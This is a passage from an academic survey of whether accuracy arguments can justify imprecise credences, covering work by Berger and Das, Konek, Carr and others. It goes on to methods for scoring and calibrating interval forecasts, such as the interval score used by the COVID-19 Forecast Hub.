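The interval must score like the same precise credence whether the outcome is heads or tails. Suppose instead that it scored like 0.3 for heads, with a penalty of 0.49, and like 0.5 for tails, with a penalty of 0.25. Then 0.4 would do better in both cases, with penalties of 0.36 and 0.16. If we swap 0.3 and 0.5, the interval's penalties are 0.25 and 0.09, so it does better than 0.4 in both cases. Mild immodesty and a ban on strictly dominated beliefs together rule out both possibilities. The midpoint rule satisfies all the conditions, but so do some rules that pick a different number.

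Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't think this should worry defenders of imprecision, whose usual arguments don't appeal to accuracy. They treat evidence as a separate criterion for rational belief, which can decide between equally accurate credences. This is reasonable, but Joyce can't adopt it while he holds that rules of evidence have no authority of their own. It also depends on the imprecise credence being at least as accurate as its precise rivals.

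### Two dice

Berger and Das argue that imprecise credences are often not as accurate as precise ones. They start from a gap in Schoenfield's first proof, which assumes there are only two outcomes. Suppose a person also has opinions about whether the coin is fair. There are now four possibilities. If two belief states tie in one of them, dominance no longer forces them to tie in the rest, because either may do better in another as long as it does worse in a third.

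Berger and Das close the gap by scoring each proposition separately. For a single proposition, an argument like Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's shows that every imprecise credence has a precise equivalent. They then assume Local-Global Connection, the principle that the accuracy of a whole belief state depends only on the accuracy of its credences in the individual propositions. Replacing each imprecise credence with its precise equivalent therefore leaves the whole state exactly as accurate as before. So accuracy never requires imprecision, however many outcomes there are.

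But the precise equivalents may not add up to 1. Imagine a four-sided die and a five-sided die, each from a factory that makes dice with almost any bias. A defender of imprecision would allow the vacuous interval [0, 1] for every side of both dice. Let r be the precise credence that [0, 1] scores like. The equivalents are coherent for the first die only if 4r = 1 and for the second only if 5r = 1. In at least one case they are incoherent, so by Joyce's own dominance theorem some coherent precise credences do better, and those credences also dominate the imprecise state. If we add up Brier penalties over the sides, the totals are the same whichever side lands up:

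| Credence in each side | Four-sided die | Five-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], if it scores like 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| [0, 1], if it scores like 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| [0, 1], if it scores like 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Equal precise credences (1/4 or 1/5) | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The case of a coin makes the problem worse. Let r be the precise credence that scores the same as [0, 1]. Vacuous credences in heads and tails avoid dominance only if 2r = 1, so [0, 1] must score the same as 0.5. But then equal precise credences dominate vacuous ones for every die with three or more sides. This undermines the reply that evidence can break ties in accuracy, because the precise credences are more accurate in these cases.

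### Which premise to give up

One of three replies Berger and Das consider is to give up numerical scores. This blocks the argument from the dice, but a version of Schoenfield's second proof still applies to any number of outcomes. Given Completeness, a person who has the same imprecise credence in each of n outcomes is exactly as accurate as someone who has a credence of 1/n in each. Accuracy could then require imprecision only when a person's credences differ between outcomes, which seems arbitrary. Without Completeness, the two people's credences may be incomparable in accuracy, but Berger and Das still see no accuracy-based reason to choose the imprecise ones. They accept that, on this reply, accuracy might still permit imprecise credences.

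Another reply is to require only that precise credences not be dominated. But precise equivalents add up to 1 only by coincidence, so Berger and Das expect most imprecise states to be dominated. Anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why [0, 1] is irrational for a die but not for a coin, when the evidence seems to be of the same kind.

The most promising reply is to reject Local-Global Connection. Berger and Das present a problem for it themselves. If a credal set gives [0.2, 0.8] to heads and to tails, adding an incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both leaves the range for each proposition unchanged. The principle therefore implies that the enlarged set is just as accurate, so accuracy can't explain what is wrong with it. They respond by adding a separate rule that every function in a credal set must be one that somebody could rationally hold as a precise credence. They then have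 to restrict Permission to sets that obey this rule.

They also argue that the principle is plausible for precise credences and should therefore hold in general. But a list of precise credences fully specifies a precise state, whereas a list of ranges leaves out how the functions in a credal set connect one proposition with another. Every function in the vacuous set for a die gives the sides a total of 1, and scoring each side separately ignores this. We could instead score the set by the function at its centre, which gives each side 1/4 for one die and 1/5 for the other. The imprecise state would then tie with a coherent precise one, and nothing would dominate it. So the dice are a serious problem for measures that score each proposition separately, but they don't show that every numerical measure makes imprecision irrational. Even on the revised measure, though, accuracy gives no reason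 to prefer the imprecise state to the precise one.

### Rewarding the best member of a set

Konek has tried to find such a reason by rejecting Probabilistic Admissibility. As Berger and Das describe his measure, the penalty for a credal set is

α × (penalty of its most accurate member) + (1 − α) × (penalty of its least accurate member),

where α is more than 1/2. He combines this with a Hurwicz criterion, a decision rule that rates each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. His idea is that a precise credence takes too great a risk with accuracy when the evidence is thin.

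For an interval that extends a distance h on either side of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 + h² − (2α − 1)h, however the coin lands. It is lowest when h = α − 0.5, so the best of these intervals is [1 − α, α]. If α is 0.75, the interval [0.25, 0.75] has a penalty of 0.1875, while 0.5 and [0, 1] both have 0.25. Because each option's penalty is the same however the coin lands, every Hurwicz criterion ranks [0.25, 0.75] above the other two.

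This accuracy-based argument supports imprecise credences, but the wrong ones. The calculation doesn't use the evidence. Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, objects that the width of the interval depends on how a person weighs closeness to the truth against distance from error, not on what they know about the chances. The measure also scores [0.25, 0.75] better than 0.5 for a coin you know is fair, which conflicts with the Principal Principle, as Builes and colleagues note. The result also depends heavily on α. With equal weights, every interval has a penalty h² higher than its midpoint's, so imprecision is never rational.

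### Distance from chance

Carr's own proposal changes what counts as perfect accuracy. A full belief is perfectly accurate when it is true, but perhaps a credence is perfectly accurate when it matches the objective chance. On this view, if an event with a chance of 0.3 happens, someone whose credence was 0.3 got it right, and someone who was certain it would happen did not.

Carr gives each credal set two scores, one for its member closest to the chance and one for its member furthest away. The decision rule first discards any set whose closest-member score is weakly dominated across the chances that the evidence leaves open. Among the remaining sets, it then discards those whose furthest-member score is weakly dominated. In Carr's example, the chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With squared distances, the scores at those three chances are:

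| Credence in heads | Closest member | Furthest member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 | 0.09, 0, 0.09 |
| {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} | 0, 0, 0 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.36 |
| [0, 1] | 0, 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.25, 0.64 |

The first step eliminates 0.5 and the second eliminates [0, 1], leaving the set that matches the evidence. The interval [0.2, 0.8] has the same scores as the three-member set, so the rule determines what the lowest and highest values in a credence should be, but not whether the credence may omit values between them.

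Carr grants that no argument based on a single quantity called "the inaccuracy" of a credal set can succeed, and compares a set to a large campus, whose distance from an apartment depends on whether you care about the nearest building or the furthest. Carr may be conceding too much, because Schoenfield's first proof works only if there are two ways for things to turn out. Here there are three possible chances, so a tie at one of them doesn't guarantee a tie at the others.

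The order of the steps is harder to defend. If the rule started with the furthest member, 0.5 would eliminate both of the others, and Carr acknowledges that the argument depends on this choice. Another problem is that once someone has tossed a fair coin out of your sight, the chance of heads is already 0 or 1, so the rule recommends [0, 1] although 0.5 still seems right. Carr fixes this with further steps that compare chances at different times, but there is no such fix for testimony. If a witness who is 90% reliable tells you that the coin landed heads, you still can't rule out tails, so your lower probability stays at 0 and the testimony makes no difference.

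Carr, who doubts that rationality ever requires imprecise credences, replies that this is a problem for anyone who thinks credences should cover the whole range of possible chances. The proposal therefore shows what a defender of that view could say about accuracy, but it replaces truth with chance as the target.

### Switching without evidence

If accuracy permits imprecise credences without requiring them, a person may be able to adopt and abandon them at will. Builes and colleagues describe Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but who would enjoy believing that there is. Suppose that each credence in a set has its own penalty, and that one set is more accurate than another only if every credence in the first is more accurate than every credence in the second. Then, because [0, 1] contains both 0.1 and 0.9, accuracy gives Delia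 no reason not to move from 0.1 to [0, 1] and then from [0, 1] to 0.9, even though she has no new evidence at either step.

A numerical measure such as the midpoint rule blocks this route, because 0.5 is the only precise credence that ties with [0, 1]. It still allows someone who knows that a coin is fair to move from 0.5 to [0, 1], contrary to the Principal Principle. A separate rule against changing one's mind without evidence would stop both moves, but Builes and colleagues doubt that accuracy could justify it.

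They prefer to drop scores and judge credences by the guesses they allow. When you have to choose between two answers, a guess is forbidden if you are more confident in the other answer. If your credence in rain is 0.4 and you have to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads, you must guess heads. If you widened your credence to [0.3, 0.7], you could guess either. From your present point of view, the only effect of widening is to allow worse guesses, so you have a reason to stay at 0.4. For the same reason, Delia should stay at 0.1, and a person who knows that a coin is fair should stay at 0.5.

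Accuracy does, however, permit moving from an imprecise credence to a precise one. Someone with the credence [0.3, 0.7] would have an accuracy-based reason not to move to 0.4 only if every probability in their credal set favoured staying, and 0.4 does not. So a person may hold [0.05, 0.95] about the mystery coin, but they may also replace it with any number in the interval, even 0.05 or 0.95, without learning anything new. Builes and colleagues expect many readers to find this counterintuitive. They point out that someone who follows an ambiguity-averse decision rule such as Γ-maximin could have a practical reason to keep the interval, because a credence of 0.95 would lead them to accept bets that now look reckless to them.

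## Scoring and calibrating interval forecasts

Anyone who collects interval forecasts needs a way to grade them, whether or not accuracy can justify imprecise credences. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a large public forecasting project graded its interval forecasts with a continuous, real-valued score. The impossibility theorem didn't apply because the project's intervals were of a different kind from imprecise credences.

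### Intervals for quantities

A 90% prediction interval for next week's hospital admissions is a range of admissions, say 400 to 700, that has a 90% probability of containing the true number. A forecaster with one exact probability distribution can give such an interval. An imprecise credence in rain is a range of probabilities, which a forecaster with an exact probability of rain doesn't have.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Delphi group ran with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected prediction intervals from modelling teams around the world. As Konek reports, the group graded them with the interval score. The penalty for the interval [l, u] is

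(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval),

where α is the probability that the interval should leave out, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. If 750 patients are admitted, the forecast [400, 700] receives a penalty of 300 + 20 × 50 = 1,300. The wider forecast [400, 800] would have received only 400.

The factor 2/α gives precise forecasters the right incentive. When α is 0.1, raising the upper end by one patient always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but it removes 20 from the penalty for a miss if the true number is higher still. This is worth doing until the probability of a higher number falls to 1/20. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5% of the probability on each side.

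The Delphi group averaged the scores of intervals at several levels of α. By November 2021 it was using these averages to choose the ten models with the best record over the previous 12 weeks and combine their forecasts, with more weight on the better ones. Konek counts this as scoring imprecise forecasts because the assessors treated the endpoints as lower and upper expectations. But an interval's width doesn't show how imprecise a team's opinion is, because a team with a fully precise model also gives a wide interval if its model implies that admissions are hard to predict.

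The difference becomes clear if we apply the interval score to a yes/no event, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. These reports get the same penalty whatever the weather:

| Report | Penalty if α = 0.2 | Penalty if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| [0.25, 0.75] | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

When α is 0.2, forecasters should report an interval that has at least an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so anyone whose probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.9 should report [0, 1]. This includes a forecaster with the credence [0.2, 0.6] and one who is certain that the chance of rain is exactly 0.5.

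In the limiting case α = 1, an interval with midpoint m has a penalty of 2(1 − m) if it rains and 2m if it stays dry, so the width has no effect. The penalty is twice the distance between the midpoint and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Values of α between 0.2 and 1 don't help, because the expected penalty still changes at a constant rate as an endpoint moves, so a precise forecaster does best by putting each endpoint at 0 or 1.

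Another option is to remove the imprecision before scoring. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which concerns a medical expert system, converts imprecise assessments into precise ones and applies the Brier score. The resulting scores are easy to compare, but they don't measure how wide the original assessments were.

### Checking intervals against frequencies

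Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies with which the events occur. A precise forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she forecasts at 0.7 occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends the idea to intervals by testing whether the number of events that occurred lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. If a forecaster gives [0.6, 0.8] for each of 100 events, the sums are 60 and 80, so she passes if, say, 72 of the events occur.

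The check can miss large errors if it pools different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives [0.8, 1] for 50 events, of which 20 occur, and [0, 0.2] for another 50, of which 30 occur. The total of 50 lies between the sum of the lower bounds, 40, and the sum of the upper bounds, 60, although the forecaster was badly wrong about both groups. Checking each group separately is safer.

An honest forecaster can also fail by bad luck. If the 100 events forecast at [0.6, 0.8] are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, there is about a 46% chance that more than 80 will occur. Precise forecasts have the same problem, since a count almost never matches a forecast exactly. *A Unifying Perspective* suggests widening each precise forecast by a small margin that can shrink as the number of forecasts grows.

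However, a forecaster who always reports [0, 1] can never fail. A useful grade must therefore take account of width as well as fit.

### Combining fit and width

The impossibility theorem doesn't forbid adding a penalty for width to a penalty for poor fit. It implies that, for a single event, no continuous sum of this kind can make honesty the only best policy for every forecaster. The position is different for a long series of events. Suppose that we apply the interval score to the frequency, with α = 0.2, and that 72 of 100 events occur:

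| Report for every event | Width | Penalty for poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| [0.7, 0.75] | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the events share an unknown chance between 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose the series is long enough for the frequency to match the chance. An honest report gets a penalty of 0.2 whatever the chance is. Trimming 0.01 from both ends reduces the width penalty by 0.02 but adds a penalty of 0.1 if the chance is 0.6 or 0.8. Under Γ-maximin, [0.6, 0.8] is therefore her only best report.

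This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's proof relies on having only two possible outcomes and a frequency can take many values. But the result depends on the decision rule. Under E-admissibility, the forecaster would report a single number, since a correct one receives no penalty.

It also depends on the forecaster having the same opinion about every event. Suppose her credence in rain is [0.8, 1] on half the days and [0, 0.2] on the other half. Her average penalty is 0.2 whether she reports honestly or reports [0.4, 0.6] every day, so she scores no better for being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

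In a short series, calibration scores can even penalise this ability. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Seidenfeld showed that such scores are improper for precise forecasters. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 for each of five days and 0.1 for each of another five, and she treats the days as independent. The score groups days by forecast, and the penalty is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency of rain, averaged over the days. If she reports her credences honestly, each group's frequency has a variance of 0.09/5, so she expects a penalty of 0.018. If she reports 0.5 every day, all ten days form one group and she expects a penalty of only 0.009. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty per day would be 0.09 if she were honest and 0.25 if she always reported 0.5.

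### When the best forecast is not calibrated

For precise forecasts, the true probability has the lowest expected penalty under any proper score and is also calibrated. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) show that minimizing the expected penalty can conflict with calibration when forecasts are imprecise.

Fröhlich and Williamson assume that a set of probabilities generates the data, as when someone tosses a series of coins with different biases. A decision maker receives a forecast and uses Γ-maximin to choose an action based on it. The forecast's penalty is the loss from that action. Fröhlich and Williamson rate the forecast by its highest expected penalty over the set of probabilities that generates the data.

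No forecast rates better than the generating set, so the rule is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because for any loss function there is some set whose rating a single probability can match. But for every forecast that is really different from the generating set, there is some decision problem where the generating set does strictly better. This gives forecasters a reason to report a set when they don't know which decision their forecast will inform.

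Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by treating the forecaster as an insurer who covers the decision maker's losses. The premium is the highest expected loss across the forecast's probabilities. A forecast is calibrated if the highest expected value of loss minus premium, across the set of probabilities that generates the data, is exactly zero. If that value is positive, the forecaster charges too little and can go bankrupt.

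An example shows how the aims come apart. In the west, 70% of days are cloudy and it rains on 20% of the cloudy days. In the east, 50% of days are cloudy and it rains on 60% of them. It never rains on clear days. The forecaster can see whether it is cloudy but doesn't know the region, and the loss is the Brier score of the number that the decision maker acts on. These are the average daily amounts:

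| Forecast on cloudy days | Loss in the west | Premium in the west | Loss in the east | Premium in the east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.140 | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| {0.2, 0.6} | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A forecast of 0.4 has the lowest possible worst-case loss, 0.14. But it implies an expected loss of 0.24 per cloudy day, or only 0.12 per day in the east, which makes the premium there too low. Given the forecast {0.2, 0.6}, the decision maker acts on 0.5 and loses 0.25 on every cloudy day. The premium covers this loss exactly, but the worst-case loss rises to 0.175, so the imprecise forecast leads to worse decisions even though it gives a more accurate estimate of losses.

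Fröhlich and Williamson found a similar pattern in US survey data, where they trained simple models to predict whether a person has a job and treated the 50 states as separate data sources. Their imprecise forecast consisted of the predictions of 50 models, one for each state. In three of four decision problems, its worst-state loss on new data was higher than that of all six precise forecasts. But across all their datasets, the losses it predicted were rarely too low, whereas those predicted by the precise forecasts were sometimes far too low.

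They conjecture that earlier attempts at scoring imprecise forecasts failed because they assumed that a single unknown probability generates the data. Under that assumption, the best forecast is that probability, which is precise. The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because someone with the credence [0.2, 0.6] in rain tomorrow may well think that there is one true chance and not know what it is.

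### Penalties for two kinds of error

Konek keeps continuous, real-valued scores and gives up strict propriety. He treats an opinion as a guide to which gambles are acceptable. Once the outcome is known, a gamble that was judged acceptable but loses money is a type 1 error, and a gamble that was not judged acceptable but makes money is a type 2 error. The score adds up both kinds of error.

A simplified version uses only a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Someone with the credence [a, b] is willing to buy the ticket at any price up to a and to sell it at any price from b upwards. Between a and b they do neither. If we add up the losses and missed gains over all prices from 0 to 1, and count losses k times as heavily as missed gains, the penalties are

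½[(1 − a)² + k(1 − b)²] if it rains, and ½[ka² + b²] if it stays dry.

When k is 1, the penalty is the average of the endpoints' Brier scores, and a forecaster with a precise credence does best to report it. When k is 3, reporting [0.25, 0.75] gives a penalty of 0.375 whatever the outcome, while reporting either 0.5 or [0, 1] gives a penalty of 0.5. Someone whose credence is exactly 0.5 would then do best to report [0.25, 0.75].

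The choice of k also determines which intervals a forecaster can report without being dominated by another interval. With k = 3, [0.2, 0.6] has a penalty of 0.56 if it rains and 0.24 if it stays dry. The interval [0.16, 0.63] dominates it because its penalties are lower in both cases, at about 0.558 and 0.237. [0.2, 0.6] is undominated only when k is about 2.45.

This fits Konek's aim of finding, for each coherent opinion, a score under which nothing dominates that opinion and every undominated report is coherent. For events with three possible outcomes, he gives a construction he calls "lamentably baroque". Nothing dominates the chosen opinion under the resulting score, but the claim that all incoherent opinions are dominated depends on two conjectures he leaves unproved.

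The construction starts from a particular opinion, so a weather service can't use it to discover an opinion it doesn't already know. The service could still choose a value of k to suit its purposes. Konek suggests, for example, that public health officials might want experts to report as if they were more worried about type 1 errors than they are.

### Telling forecasters how to resolve ambiguity

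*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* begins with an impossibility proof that doesn't assume continuity. It counts a score as proper only if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's credal set. If the forecaster's credal set is the vacuous interval [0, 1], reporting [0, 1] must therefore do at least as well as reporting 0.7 under the probability 0.7. If the forecaster's credence is exactly 0.7, reporting 0.7 must do at least as well as reporting [0, 1], also under the probability 0.7. The two reports therefore tie under that probability, so the score can't be strictly proper.

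The paper's solution is to involve the decision maker who will use the forecast. The decision maker announces in advance how they will resolve ambiguity, for instance by averaging the probabilities in the set, then acts on the forecast and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting gain or loss. The forecaster evaluates her own options by the announced rule, so no report does better than an honest one. But if the rule is to use the midpoint, a forecaster with the credence [0.4, 0.6] does equally well by reporting 0.5.

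To break such ties, the decision maker announces only the odds in advance and draws the rule at random after receiving the report. For a single event, they might draw a weight w uniformly from 0 to 1 and treat the report [a, b] as the single forecast (1 − w)a + wb. In a simulation with the credence [0.4, 0.6], the honest interval had a better expected score than any other report.

This result assumes that the forecaster applies the drawn weight to her own credence too. If w turns out to be 0.25, she must evaluate the report as if the chance of rain were 0.45. But the draw has no effect on the weather, so she has no obvious reason to do this. If she simply averages her Brier penalty over the draw, an interval with midpoint m costs

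(outcome − m)² + width²/12.

She can therefore hedge by reporting only the midpoint, which removes the second term whatever the weather. This lowers her penalty by about 0.003 for [0.4, 0.6] and 0.083 for [0, 1]. This kind of failure follows from the impossibility theorem, because averaging over the draw produces a continuous, real-valued score. Forecasters report honest intervals under this scheme if they adopt the decision maker's way of resolving ambiguity, but the random draw gives them no reason to adopt it.

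Decision makers also need to know how much caution they want. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) tries to find this out with examples that pair a precise classifier's prediction with a possibly imprecise one. It describes the closest existing work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational procedure for learning a decision maker's attitude.

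### Asking for every acceptable forecast

Schervish and colleagues recover a credal set by asking which single-number forecasts its holder finds acceptable under an ordinary strictly proper score. If the holder decides by E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the original set, so the method can distinguish the trick-factory credence {1/4, 3/4} from the whole interval [1/4, 3/4].

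Another decision rule, maximality, rejects a forecast only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the set. It allows everything from 1/4 to 3/4 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The distinction matters when the probabilities come from experts. Suppose that one expert gives two events probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, another gives them 0.6 and 0.8, and both think the events are independent. An equal mixture of their opinions gives the first event a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.56 if the second occurs. Adding the mixtures that lie between the two opinions therefore adds some in which the events are not independent, although both experts think they are.

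Γ-maximin reveals the least, and the one forecast it allows depends on the score. The forecaster with the credence [0.2, 0.6] would report 0.5 under the Brier score but about 0.577 under another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues describe.

The method avoids the impossibility theorem because it never assigns a penalty to a set. It shows what a credal set implies about a person's choices, but it doesn't give them an incentive to list every forecast they find acceptable. If the weather service scored one forecast drawn at random from the list, a forecaster could lower her average Brier penalty by reporting only the mean of the list.
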